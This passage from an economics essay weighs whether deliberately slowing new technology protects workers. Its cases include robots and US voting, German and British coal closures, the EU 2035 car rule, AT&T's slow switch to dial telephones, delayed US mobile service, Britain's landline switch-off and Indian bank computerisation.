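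They then estimated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that she would then have won the electoral college by 278 votes to 260, and that a 10 percent reduction in exposure would have changed the result in Michigan.

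Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 percentage points, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided the state, and the effect of robots need not have been large. Frey and his colleagues advise interpreting their findings with care. The correlation between robots and votes is more informative than the hypothetical election result, but it is weaker evidence than the threshing study, because robots went mainly to manufacturing regions, where people had other reasons to be unhappy in 2016.

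Other voters seem to have stayed at home. Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced employment and household incomes in US counties between 2000 and 2016, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points. Competition from Chinese imports did not lower turnout, which suggests that people respond differently to losing work to a machine than to losing it to a foreign factory. Robots could both lower turnout and help a radical candidate if some of the people they hurt stayed at home and others voted for that candidate.

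Neither response is unrest in Dimon's sense. Voting for radical change is a lawful way to object to an economic loss, and a government that delayed a technology mainly to avoid such votes would be protecting itself rather than public order. The studies also compare places with more and fewer robots, rather than places where somebody deliberately slowed their adoption. A region with few robots may have had few factories, so its votes are weak evidence of what would happen if a government restricted robots where firms wanted them.

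## Whether a slower decline of coal spared miners and their regions

Coal allows a more direct comparison than robots do. West Germany and Britain both faced competition from cheaper fuel in the late 1950s, and both protected their pits. West Germany then took sixty years to close its hard-coal mines, while Britain closed most of its pits in about ten years. Economists have followed British miners for fifteen years after they lost their jobs.

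Protecting coal meets the three tests for deliberate slowing fairly well. Buyers knew oil was cheaper, governments discouraged them from switching, and ministers defended this as a way to protect jobs and mining regions, although they also cited energy security. Protection against imported coal meets the tests less well, because imported coal is a cheaper source of the same fuel rather than a better technology.

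### Sixty years in Germany, ten in Britain

West Germany's hard-coal industry employed more than 600,000 people in 1957, just before cheap imported oil flooded the market. The government taxed the oil and used the money, along with contributions from mining companies and others, to pay for early retirement, retraining and short-term jobs for 16,000 workers. From 1963 it paid companies to close capacity. In 1968, 25 of them merged into Ruhrkohle AG, which signed purchase contracts with the steel industry and the power stations. German coal had cost more than foreign coal since 1964, so the arrangement depended on subsidies. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) describes these measures and several that worked against them. One was a tax-free bonus for every shift a miner worked, which the government introduced in 1956 to attract people to the pits and kept until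 2008, even while it was paying other miners to retire early.

Britain taxed fuel oil from 1961 and also subsidised its mines. The government began to withdraw that support in 1985, after miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures. A third of the mines closed within two years. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 26 were working by 1994, when the government privatised the industry, down from more than 200 at the start of the 1980s.

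| | German hard-coal workers | British coal workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | over 600,000 | about 700,000 |
| Around 1970 | 287,000 (1967) | about 290,000 (1970) |
| 1980 | about 187,000 | 237,000 |
| Early 1990s | about 130,000 (1990) | about 25,000 (1994) |
| 2001 | 66,000 | about 10,000 |
| 2010 | 24,207 | about 6,000 |
| Most recent or final year | 4,125 (2018) | 271 (2024) |

The German decline was fast at times. Between 1957 and 1967 the industry lost about 7 percent of its workers each year, yet unemployment in the Ruhr, the largest mining region, hardly changed until the mid-1960s. The economy was booming, and steel and metal firms hired the miners. This fits the evidence from the threshing riots, where the availability of other work nearby seems to have mattered more than the pace of change.

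German mining employment fell even faster at the end. In 2007 the German parliament passed a law to phase out the subsidies by 2018, and over those eleven years the workforce fell from 33,000 to 4,125, or by about 17 percent a year. British employment fell by about 15 percent a year between 1980 and 1994, although it fell much faster in the worst years. Germany had far fewer miners left by then, gave them eleven years' notice of the closing date, and let many of them retire in their fifties. Its success with the last miners is therefore evidence for long notice and early pensions at least as much as for a slow pace.

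### What displaced miners lost

Rud and his colleagues used a British survey that tracks the pay of 1 percent of employees from year to year by their National Insurance numbers. They found 2,152 people aged 25 to 55 who left a coal mine for the last time between 1979 and 1995. They matched each one to a manual manufacturing worker of similar age, pay and hours, from the same county where possible, and compared the two groups' earnings over the next fifteen years.

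| | First year after job loss | Fifteen years later | Total loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners in work | 40% lower | 20% lower | 3.9 |
| Miners who returned to work within four years | 80% lower | 10–20% lower | 4.0 |
| All miners | 90% lower | 30% lower | 6.0 |

With later losses discounted by 5 percent a year, the highest total is about £100,000 per miner in 2000 prices. A comparable American study of mass layoffs found that workers lost 1.7 years' pay over two decades, so the miners' losses were exceptionally large.

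The highest figure is probably somewhat too high, because it treats anyone who disappears from the survey as earning nothing, including people who became self-employed. All the estimates cover only earnings, not redundancy pay or benefits. Part of a miner's old wage compensated for dangerous work, so losing that part is not a pure loss. But even the cautious estimates are very large, and they remain so when the researchers compare miners with metalworkers or count only those who worked underground.

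About two thirds of the highest estimate comes from lower pay in later jobs and one third from lack of work. Using German employment records, Haywood, Janser and Koch (2024) similarly find in *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* that unemployment accounts for only a small part of coal workers' losses when their jobs end. A policy that only gets miners into new jobs, whatever the pay, would leave most of these losses in place.

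German miners seem to have fared much better. Furnaro and colleagues report that none went directly into unemployment, because all either retired early or moved to another job. Underground workers could claim "adjustment money" from the age of 50, for up to five years, until their pension began. This money replaced only part of their former pay, and employers had to add to it if it came to less than 60 percent of that pay.

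Many British miners also left work for good, but on worse terms. Rud and colleagues cite a study of men who had been miners in 1981. Ten years later, only about 30 percent had jobs, and around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Some were certainly ill, since mining damages health. Others were in effect unemployed and lived on sickness benefits, which served roughly the same purpose as adjustment money in Germany but gave them less income and less dignity.

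It is hard to say how much of the difference came from speed, because the British study compares miners with other workers, not miners who lost their jobs quickly with miners who lost them slowly. British miners also lost their jobs when national unemployment was high, and they had weaker benefits.

One estimate isolates the effect of pace. In an earlier version of their paper, Haywood and colleagues calculated that closing Germany's remaining coal industry in 2030 instead of 2038 would increase workers' losses by a third. The later exit would therefore spare workers, through attrition, a quarter of the losses from the earlier one. But wage insurance would remove 80 to 99 percent of the losses at what they consider a reasonable cost. If those figures are even roughly right, compensation protects coal workers far better than delay does.

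### What happened to the coalfields

Mining regions can suffer even if every miner retires comfortably, because the next generation still needs work. Unemployment in the Ruhr was 1.6 percent in 1973, 15.1 percent in 1987 and 16.4 percent in 2005. It averaged about 11 percent in the decade or so before the last mine closed.

Slow decline may have made this worse. In the late 1960s the state government tried to attract new industries to the Ruhr, but coal and steel companies owned much of the suitable land and refused to sell it, even land they hardly used. Some of the companies feared that newcomers would compete for their skilled workers. New firms settled elsewhere, a problem Germans called "ground lock". Furnaro and colleagues conclude that early policies to strengthen the old industries prevented a transition and left large public debts. *Germany*, a World Resources Institute case study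 of the region, also blames long opposition to the phase-out for higher costs.

But the government also used the time to build things the Ruhr lacked. The region had no university until the mid-1960s, and its towns, which had grown up around separate mines, were poorly connected. The first regional programme, from 1968 to 1971, spent DM17 billion on universities, roads, railways and other projects. Some researchers credit it with starting the region's recovery, while others think the good years of the early 1970s were just part of the economic cycle.

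About 5.7 million people live in Britain's former coalfields, and almost all of the former miners there have now reached pension age. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) compares these places with the rest of the country.

| | Former coalfields | Great Britain | Main regional cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee jobs per 100 residents of working age | 57 | 73 | 88 |
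| Population growth, 2011–21 | 3.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Residents aged 16–34 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 31.8% |

Official unemployment in the coalfields is now in line with the national average, but one in six people of working age claims some kind of out-of-work benefit. Full-time workers earn 6 to 7 percent less per hour than average, and 43 percent of English coalfield neighbourhoods are among the most deprived 30 percent in the country.

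The coalfields eventually gained new jobs, 220,000 of them between 2012 and 2022. Many were in warehouses, which now employ nearly as many people there as coal did just before the strike. Recovery varies widely, however. Fothergill and colleagues studied four pit villages and found that Grimethorpe, Easington and Maerdy were still a long way from recovery, while Aylesham in Kent had reversed its decline.

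The pit closures can't explain all of the present hardship. *Still Digging Deeper*, a report on austerity in the coalfields, finds that public spending cuts since 1984 have fallen disproportionately on these areas and other places that lost their industry. A region that loses its main employer and then much of its public funding will probably do worse than one that loses only the employer.

Comparing the Ruhr's 11 percent unemployment with the British average doesn't show that a fast decline did no harm, because many British people without work claim sickness benefits and don't count as unemployed. The regions also differed to begin with. The Ruhr is a dense cluster of large cities, including Dortmund and Essen, while many British miners lived in isolated villages with one employer. The Ruhr also lost much of its steel industry, so some of its unemployment would have occurred whatever happened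 to coal.

East Germany shows that a generous welfare state doesn't guarantee a gentle decline. More than 100,000 people lost jobs in East German lignite, or brown coal, between 1989 and 1994. Reunification gave them access to West German social insurance, but they had nothing like the Ruhr's decades of preparation. Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2022) compared the Ruhr with the eastern lignite region of Lusatia and concluded that governments should plan early for a region's future and pay attention to timing. The comparison is imperfect because most of the East German economy was collapsing at the same time and miners had few other employers.

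The slow German decline protected miners much better than it protected mining regions. Gradualists can claim some success in the Ruhr at looking after existing workers. Their case is weaker if they also promise that extra time will bring new industry, because time helped only where somebody used it to free land, build colleges and connect towns.

### What it cost to keep the pits open

The German government gave the hard-coal industry €289 billion in direct subsidies between 1950 and 2008, or €331 billion including indirect ones, according to an estimate that Furnaro and colleagues cite. Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt (2006), economists at the RWI research institute in Essen, put the aid since 1958 at well over €135 billion. Their total is not adjusted for inflation, so it understates the real value of older payments.

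The subsidy per job rose as the industry shrank. Frondel and colleagues calculated that it increased from about €16,000 in 1980 to €60,000 in 2005. Another estimate for 2005 is €75,000. In 2018, the last year of production, the government paid €967 million to an industry with 4,125 miners, or about €234,000 per miner, though the costs of winding down the mines probably inflate that figure.

By 2005 the subsidy per worker in German coal mining was higher than the industry's average salary, so the government could have saved money by closing the mines and paying every miner a full salary to stay at home. In the industry's last decades, the subsidies therefore failed the earlier test that a delay must spare workers more than it costs. They may have passed it in the 1960s and 1970s, when the gap between German and foreign coal prices was smaller.

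Advocates of a slow exit argued that waiting would at least reduce the cost of early retirement. This was the main issue in 2007, when several organisations wanted to end the subsidies by 2012 and estimated that doing so would save between €4 billion and €10 billion in subsidies and environmental damage. Unions, mining companies and mostly Social Democratic politicians secured 2018 instead, so that more miners could work until retirement. About 17,600 miners still had jobs in 2012. If the organisations' estimate was right, the six extra years cost between €227,000 and €568,000 per miner, more than most displaced British miners appear to have lost.

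The adjustment payments that actually protected the last miners cost €100 million in 2017, compared with more than €1 billion for coal subsidies. More miners would have claimed the payments if the pits had closed sooner, and some would have been too young to qualify, but there was plenty of money to make the scheme more generous.

Frondel and colleagues proposed to stop mining at once and employ some of the miners to close the pits and repair the damage. They thought most of the rest could find new jobs with the help of severance pay. They were too optimistic about wages, given what happened in Britain, and unemployment in the Ruhr was above 16 percent the year before they wrote. But the repair work they proposed was necessary. In 2019 the foundation responsible for the mines' permanent upkeep spent €291 million, mostly on pumping out mine water and keeping sunken land from flooding, and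 it will have to keep paying for as long as people live there.

German coal also cost customers more than imports. Sinn (2001), in *Save our Coal!*, estimated that American coal cost Germany DM82 a tonne, half the subsidised price of German coal and a quarter of the cost of mining it. For years German households paid a surcharge on their electricity bills, the *Kohlepfennig* or "coal penny", to support the mines.

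Pollution is harder to attribute to the mining subsidies. ODI's *Country brief* estimates that German coal-fired power caused more than 4,000 premature deaths in 2013 and health costs of between €6.1 billion and €11.8 billion. In 2015 coal power produced 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 28 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Most of this had little to do with the subsidies, because German power stations also burned lignite and imported hard coal. Without the subsidies, many would have burned more foreign coal and polluted about as much.

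Mining itself did add to emissions, though, because German coal lay deep underground and extracting it released more carbon dioxide and methane than open-pit mining abroad. Frondel and colleagues estimated that ending German mining could deliver almost a quarter of the cuts that Europe's carbon market required of German industry in 2008–12. Delay probably did the most environmental harm where protection kept power stations from switching to gas, as it did briefly in Britain.

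### Britain's pause on new gas-fired power stations

In December 1997 Britain's new Labour government stopped approving most new gas-fired power stations while it reviewed the electricity market. The coal industry's main contracts with the power companies were about to expire, and many of the remaining miners stood to lose their jobs. A modern gas-fired station produced cheaper electricity than a new coal-fired one and emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide. In October 1998 ministers turned the pause into a formal policy of "stricter consents", which they lifted in November 2000.

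Ministers justified the pause by saying that flaws in the wholesale electricity market gave gas an unfair advantage and that the country needed a mix of fuels. They promised to relax the policy once they had reformed the market. Protecting miners was widely understood to be a motive, but it wasn't the main stated reason, so the pause is a partial case of deliberate slowing, much like Oregon's petrol rule.

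The policy delayed gas-fired stations that didn't yet have permission, but companies kept building those that did, and gas rose from about a third of British electricity in 1998 to about two fifths in 2000. Coal-fired stations probably ran more for a few years than they would have otherwise, and they revived later when gas became expensive.

But this did little for miners, because a coal-fired station can burn coal from anywhere. From 2001 Britain imported more coal than it mined. The last large deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in December 2015. That year the government decided to end coal power by 2025 (Brauers, Oei and Walk, *Comparing coal phase-out pathways*), and the last coal-fired station shut in September 2024. By then the country had only 271 coal workers (Coal Authority, 2024). The pause protected the coal industry's customers but was too short to let many miners retire.

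### Germany's 2038 coal exit

Germany ended hard-coal mining in 2018 but continued to mine lignite and burn imported hard coal. That June the government appointed a commission of interested groups to plan the end of coal power. WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* reports that the industry directly employed 32,800 people that year, and that between 60,000 and 86,000 people worked along its supply chain. A 2020 law requires every coal-fired power station and lignite mine to close by 2038. In 2022 the government and the energy company RWE agreed to bring the date forward to 2030 in the Rhineland, but the eastern regions kept 2038.

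The government promised the coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for research institutes, railways, business parks and similar projects. That is between €465,000 and €667,000 for every job in the supply chain. Older workers get adjustment money modelled on the hard-coal scheme. The subsidies of the 1960s kept mines open, but almost none of this regional money does, so the policy sets a late closing date while starting early to replace the jobs. It will take years to find out whether this works in Lusatia, which is more rural than the Ruhr and has fewer other employers.

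The law allows operators to burn coal until 2038 but does not oblige them to. When it passed, cheap renewable power had already made many coal stations unprofitable, and some owners were closing them early. The 2038 date slows the exit only where coal is still profitable or the grid needs it.

In late 2026 the 2038 date was still in force, but the government was considering an earlier one. *Fahrplan für den Ausstieg aus fossilen Energien* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that in September the cabinet adopted a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels that includes examining a coal exit in 2035. The economy ministry was late with a review of the exit that should inform that decision. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026) attributed the delay to slow planning of the gas-fired power stations meant to fill in when wind and sunshine are short. The lag is in building coal's replacement, and more help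 for miners would not shorten it.

### The European Union's 2035 car rule

The European Union (EU) is loosening its 2035 deadline for ending carbon dioxide emissions from the exhausts of new cars. The deadline, set by a law adopted in 2023, in practice rules out petrol and diesel engines. Carmakers and their suppliers employ many people to build engines and gearboxes, and electric cars don't need the conventional kinds.

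In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target for cars from a 100 percent cut in average emissions to a 90 percent cut, compared with 2021. In October 2026 the three large centrist groups in the European Parliament agreed on 87.5 percent, as Padeanu reports in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30. Manufacturers could make up part of the difference with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU. The committee also wants to lower the 2035 target for vans from 100 to 80 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

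None of this was law by early December 2026. Durán (2026) writes in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* that the Parliament planned another vote that month. The Parliament must then agree on a final text with the member governments.

Loosening the rule isn't quite deliberate slowing, because the original law was meant to make people adopt electric cars faster than prices alone would, and a weaker version mostly removes some of that pressure. Buyers can still choose an electric car if they find it cheaper or better, whereas a West German power company with a purchase contract had to buy expensive coal.

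Weakening the 2035 rule could still affect how workers adjust. German miners knew from 2007 when their industry would end, and parliament kept to the date. An engine-plant worker who retrained because of the 2035 rule now sees the target weakening nine years before it takes effect. Colleagues who waited may conclude they were right, and they will have less reason to believe the next deadline.

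## Telephone networks that changed over slowly

AT&T took about as long to replace its local telephone operators as Germany took to close its hard-coal mines, though AT&T wasn't trying to protect anyone. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which came to run most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators with machines on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, off California.

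The delay was mostly diffusion lag, and Feigenbaum and Gross used the company's archives to trace its causes.

### The thirty years before AT&T began

An operator connected a call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In Strowger's system, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange and moved a series of selectors until they completed the circuit. The first commercial exchange of this kind opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), Strowger offered the technology to the Bell companies, AT&T's local subsidiaries, but they did not reply.

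Independent telephone companies, rather than Bell, bought automatic switches, mostly in small towns where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Bell's managers thought operators gave better service. An operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police. The managers thought a dial made customers do the work themselves.

In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic switches neither saved money nor improved service. They did not match operators on speed and accuracy until about 1917. For most of those thirty years, then, AT&T was not holding back a technology it knew to be better.

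AT&T changed its mind because its network had grown. A network with *N* subscribers has *N* × (*N* − 1) / 2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In a large city, a call might pass through several operators, each of whom had to learn more exchange names and switchboard positions. Operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce by the 1920s, and a 1930 company memo warned that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

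Price gives more weight to the steep rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate any earlier, so local labour shortages probably didn't determine which cities automated first. A national rise in wages could still have prompted AT&T to begin automating.

### The sixty years it took to finish

In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities and expected it to cut the number of operators there by 70 to 80 percent. But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and handled emergencies. Automating an exchange also required new equipment, telephones and directories, and sometimes a new building. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers.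 AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers, so callers could dial the first letters of the name.

Feigenbaum and Gross built a small model of this problem. A firm performs several activities that all depend on one central task, here the switching of calls. Automating any task lowers the cost of each activity it enters by *α* / 2. An activity also costs *β* less if it uses the same kind of technology as the central task. The cost of an activity is then

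- 1 − *β* if the firm automates nothing,
- 1 − *α* / 2 if it automates only the central task,
- 1 − *α* − *β* if it automates everything.

With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.15, automating only the switchboard raises the cost from 0.85 to 0.90, while automating everything lowers it to 0.65. The firm should either change nothing or automate everything, which means buying new equipment for every activity. It may therefore be sensible to wait until the machines improve or the market grows, even when a machine already does the central task more cheaply.

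Market size mattered most once automation had begun. If the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. Among the cities Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the largest got dial service first.

| First dial service | Cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–25 | 62 | 117,000 |
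| 1926–30 | 114 | 44,000 |
| 1931–35 | 67 | 18,000 |
| 1936–40 | 60 | 9,000 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of cities outside the largest 500. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, where switching to dial saved little. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it finally switched.

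AT&T had financial reasons to automate even though it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators set its prices to allow it a certain return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy expensive equipment, and it often raised its rates when it introduced dial service. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, were no quicker. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. Since all three countries took more than half a century under different owners and rules, a decision to protect American operators is unlikely to explain much of the delay.

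### Public anger during the Depression

The best evidence of deliberate slowing comes from the 1930s. Local newspapers regularly reported how many operators would lose their jobs when a town switched to dial. The federal government published several studies, including *Dial telephone and unemployment* (1932), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted in 1936. Congress eventually held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions. Feigenbaum and Gross include this scrutiny among AT&T's obstacles.

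Automation did slow down. In the table above, the number of cities getting their first dial service fell from 114 in the late 1920s to 67 in the early 1930s. It stayed low for the rest of the decade, even though the country had more telephones in 1937 than in 1927. One could cite that failure to recover as evidence of political pressure.

There are more ordinary explanations, however. More than 2.5 million households had cancelled their telephone service by 1933, according to Hagley's *By 1930, almost 41% of American housing units featured a telephone*, and a company that is losing customers has little reason to relieve crowded switchboards. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare, so fewer new plans in the worst years of the Depression would have meant fewer changeovers in the middle and later 1930s. The cities left to automate by then were also smaller, so automating them saved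 less.

AT&T also kept going. The share of its telephones with a dial rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940, in the decade when public concern about lost jobs was greatest. If it had been giving way to pressure from workers, it should have been slower to automate cities with organised operators. In fact, cities whose operators had a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, after accounting for size and other differences. (AT&T may have wanted to escape the unions, but that would be a reason to speed up.)

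Public feeling may have delayed some individual changeovers, but the evidence that it slowed the whole programme is weak. The only clear case of anyone holding the machines back was during the Second World War, when installations practically stopped because the government restricted the use of copper in response to a metal shortage, rather than out of concern for operators.

### Sixty years nationally, one night locally

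The national programme was slow, but it gave each operator little time. Technicians usually made the change at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling. They took a few minutes to cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connect them to the new equipment. Large cities changed one exchange at a time, but a town of fewer than 100,000 people normally changed all at once.

The changeover to dial was uneven across three Massachusetts mill towns. Lawrence switched in December 1924 and Worcester in June 1930, while Lowell, ten miles from Lawrence, kept its operators until March 1939. Women at the switchboards in Lowell had fourteen more years in the trade than those in Lawrence, though nobody had planned the difference.

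Because similar towns switched to dial service at such different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare them. For their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, they and their assistants reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each town switched. They matched the dates to census records from 1910 to 1940 for about 2,850 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They then compared employment changes in those 261 places with changes in others of similar size.

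They concentrated on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, since AT&T hired mainly from this group and employed no Black operators until after 1940. After a changeover, the number of these women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, and around 2 percent of all the group's jobs disappeared. The loss affected more people than that figure suggests, because turnover was so high that as many as 15 percent of the women born around 1900 may have been operators at some point.

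Even so, the share of young women with a job barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.04 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise enough that a fall about as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but possible. Evidence on what these women did instead makes the result more believable. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses also increased by about a fifth after a changeover.

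Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and restaurants took on more of the youngest women than offices did. Employment did fall after changeovers where the Depression had hit hardest, and towns that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well. As in the Ruhr and the English countryside, workers fared better where other employers nearby were hiring.

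### What happened to the women at the switchboards

The women already working as operators were harder to follow, because most of them married and changed their names between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online, where descendants had often linked a woman's records before and after her marriage. This let them trace about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared each one, where they could, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and then compared operators in towns that had automated with those in towns that hadn't.

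The table gives estimates from *Answering the Call of Automation* of how a changeover affected operators ten years after a census first recorded them in the job.

| Age at the start | Still a telephone operator | Working at all | In a lower-paid occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 5 points less likely | 4 points less likely | 7 points more likely |
| 21–25 | 7 points less likely | 3 points less likely (uncertain) | 13 points more likely |
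| 26 and over | 14 points less likely | 7 points less likely | 9 points more likely |

Older operators lost the most, because the job was more often a career for women over 25, while many younger operators would have left within a few years anyway, often to marry. In towns that kept their switchboards, operators over 25 were about 40 percentage points more likely than similar neighbours to be operators ten years later. Half of those whom automation pushed out of the job had stopped working.

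Operators who did find other work typically moved into occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. This probably understates the loss. The census did not record income until 1940, so the study uses the typical pay of each occupation and misses any pay cut within an occupation. It also misses what happened between censuses. In 1933 the federal Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them and other employers had hired 33, leaving 27 in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

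AT&T had some ways to limit the harm to operators. According to internal memos, turnover among them was up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange that made no permanent hires during the two or three years of preparation would lose between 64 and 78 percent of its staff through attrition, nearly the whole reduction that the engineers expected. Exchanges used temporary operators in the last months. Before one of the changeovers in the Women's Bureau survey, the company also asked the local chamber of commerce to help find jobs for the women it would displace. But attrition comes from people who were going to leave anyway, so it does much less for a 35-year-old who had planned to stay.

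Most of this was invisible in the national figures. Price reports that the number of operators in the United States rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around the middle of the century, because demand for telephone service grew faster than machines replaced people. An official watching that total would have seen no displacement while towns like Lawrence lost most of their operators overnight. A government that wants to slow a technology to protect existing workers therefore has to track the pace of change in the places where those workers can realistically look for work. Spreading the changeovers over sixty years helped a displaced operator only if she could move to a town that still had a switchboard, and only some operators did.

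The slow changeover does not seem to have inconvenienced telephone users much either. AT&T estimated that dialling saved 2.4 seconds per call, which came to less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

### The American wait for mobile phones

Delay does far more harm when it keeps a new service off the market. In 1947, AT&T's researchers described the idea behind the cellular network, which was to divide a city into small cells so that many callers could use the same radio frequencies at once. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the American airwaves, began considering frequencies for such a system in 1968. It did not settle the licensing rules until the early 1980s, and the first commercial service opened in Chicago in October 1983, four years after Tokyo's.

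The FCC spent those years deciding whether to take frequencies from television and whether AT&T should have the business to itself. It wasn't trying to protect jobs or public order, so this was not deliberate slowing in the sense used here. The case is useful because economists have estimated what the delay cost. In 1997, Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that it had cost American consumers about $100 billion. Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley had estimated $86 billion in 1991.

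Hausman's method starts from the fact that many people would pay more for a service than they are charged. The difference is their gain from having it, and they lose that gain for every year in which nobody may sell it. To measure it, he used prices and subscriber numbers in large American cities to estimate how demand responds to price. A 1 percent increase in price reduced demand by about half a percent. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, which gives

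yearly gain to consumers = yearly revenue / (2 × *e*),

where *e* is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 0.5, consumers gain as much again as they pay. A service with $10 billion in revenue is then worth $20 billion a year to its customers, and a year's delay costs them $10 billion.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption about demand at prices that nobody has ever been charged. Assuming a straight-line demand curve is cautious. If demand kept falling by half a percent for every 1 percent rise in price, however high the price went, the formula would give an infinite gain. The economist Timothy Bresnahan, who disputed Hausman's similar valuation of a new breakfast cereal, also questioned whether such data can separate changes in what customers want from changes in what it costs to supply them.

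A bigger problem for the mobile phone estimate is that the service people missed in the 1970s was worth less than the one they eventually got. A handheld phone cost almost $4,000 even in the mid-1980s, and one made ten years earlier would have been heavier and more expensive, so fewer people would have wanted it. However, an earlier start might have made phones cheaper sooner. The true loss could easily be half of Hausman's figure or less, but it would still be tens of billions of dollars, and the FCC's delay didn't protect any group of workers in return.

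### Britain's landline switch-off

Britain has tried a much shorter delay for a clearly defined group. BT, its main telephone company, planned to close its old analogue network by the end of 2025 and carry all landline calls over the internet. The old equipment was failing more often and spare parts were running out. But about 1.8 million people in Britain use telecare, usually an alarm button that an elderly or disabled person presses after a fall. Many of these alarms ran over analogue lines, and some don't work reliably on digital ones. Digital lines also stop working in a power cut unless the customer has a battery, whereas analogue lines carry their own power.

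In late 2023, after serious incidents in which alarms failed when customers were moved to the new network, the main telephone companies agreed with the government to stop moving customers against their will while they checked who was at risk. In May 2024 BT postponed the final closure of the old network to the end of January 2027. The delay fits the definition of deliberate slowing well because BT kept an inferior network running longer to protect people who depended on it.

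The companies had specific work to do in the extra time. They promised not to move telecare users until someone had confirmed that the alarm would work on the new line, and to offer batteries that last longer than the one hour the regulator required. BT asked local councils and alarm providers to share alarm users' telephone numbers, because a telephone company often can't tell what a customer has plugged into the phone line. For people without broadband, BT's network division introduced a temporary line that imitates the old service.

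This delay also cost little compared with the others. Anyone who wanted a digital line could still get one, so it held back only the last customers, and its main cost was thirteen more months of maintaining old equipment. The delay does less for alarm users whom nobody has identified. Some councils were slow to share their records, and someone who bought an alarm privately may not appear on any list. A later date helps these people only if a company or a relative finds the alarm before the line closes.

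## Delays that were meant to be temporary

The agreement that limited computers in 58 Indian banks from September 1983 was supposed to last three years. C. Rangarajan's *Growth of Computerisation in the Banking Industry* (1993) reports that by March 1993, almost ten years later, the banks had taken up only 28 branches for full computerisation. The public sector banks had about 39,000 branches. Rangarajan had led two official committees on the subject and was by then governor of the Reserve Bank, India's central bank.

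Two other restrictions lasted even longer. American railroads agreed in 1937 to keep firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, and were still in court over the practice in 1971. India reserved the manufacture of certain products for small firms in 1967 and ended the last of these reservations in 2015.

### Computers in India's banks

The banks' association and the largest staff union signed their first settlement on machines in 1966. It allowed accounting machines for particular tasks, such as posting ledgers and preparing payrolls. The settlement had little effect because, according to the Reserve Bank of India, the unions resisted mechanisation all along. Organisations in India installed about 100 computers between 1967 and 1971, but only two were in banking. The Reserve Bank used one for statistics and research, and the State Bank of India used the other to reconcile payments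 between its branches.

In 1969 the Indian government set up a committee on automation and employment, whose 1972 report made it mandatory to get labour's formal agreement before introducing computers. Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights* says that office workers had told the committee they saw the IBM 1401, then the most common computer in India, as a machine for saving labour rather than for getting more done. A parliamentary committee later accepted that computers would raise productivity in the long run, but thought them harmful in a country with so much unemployment.

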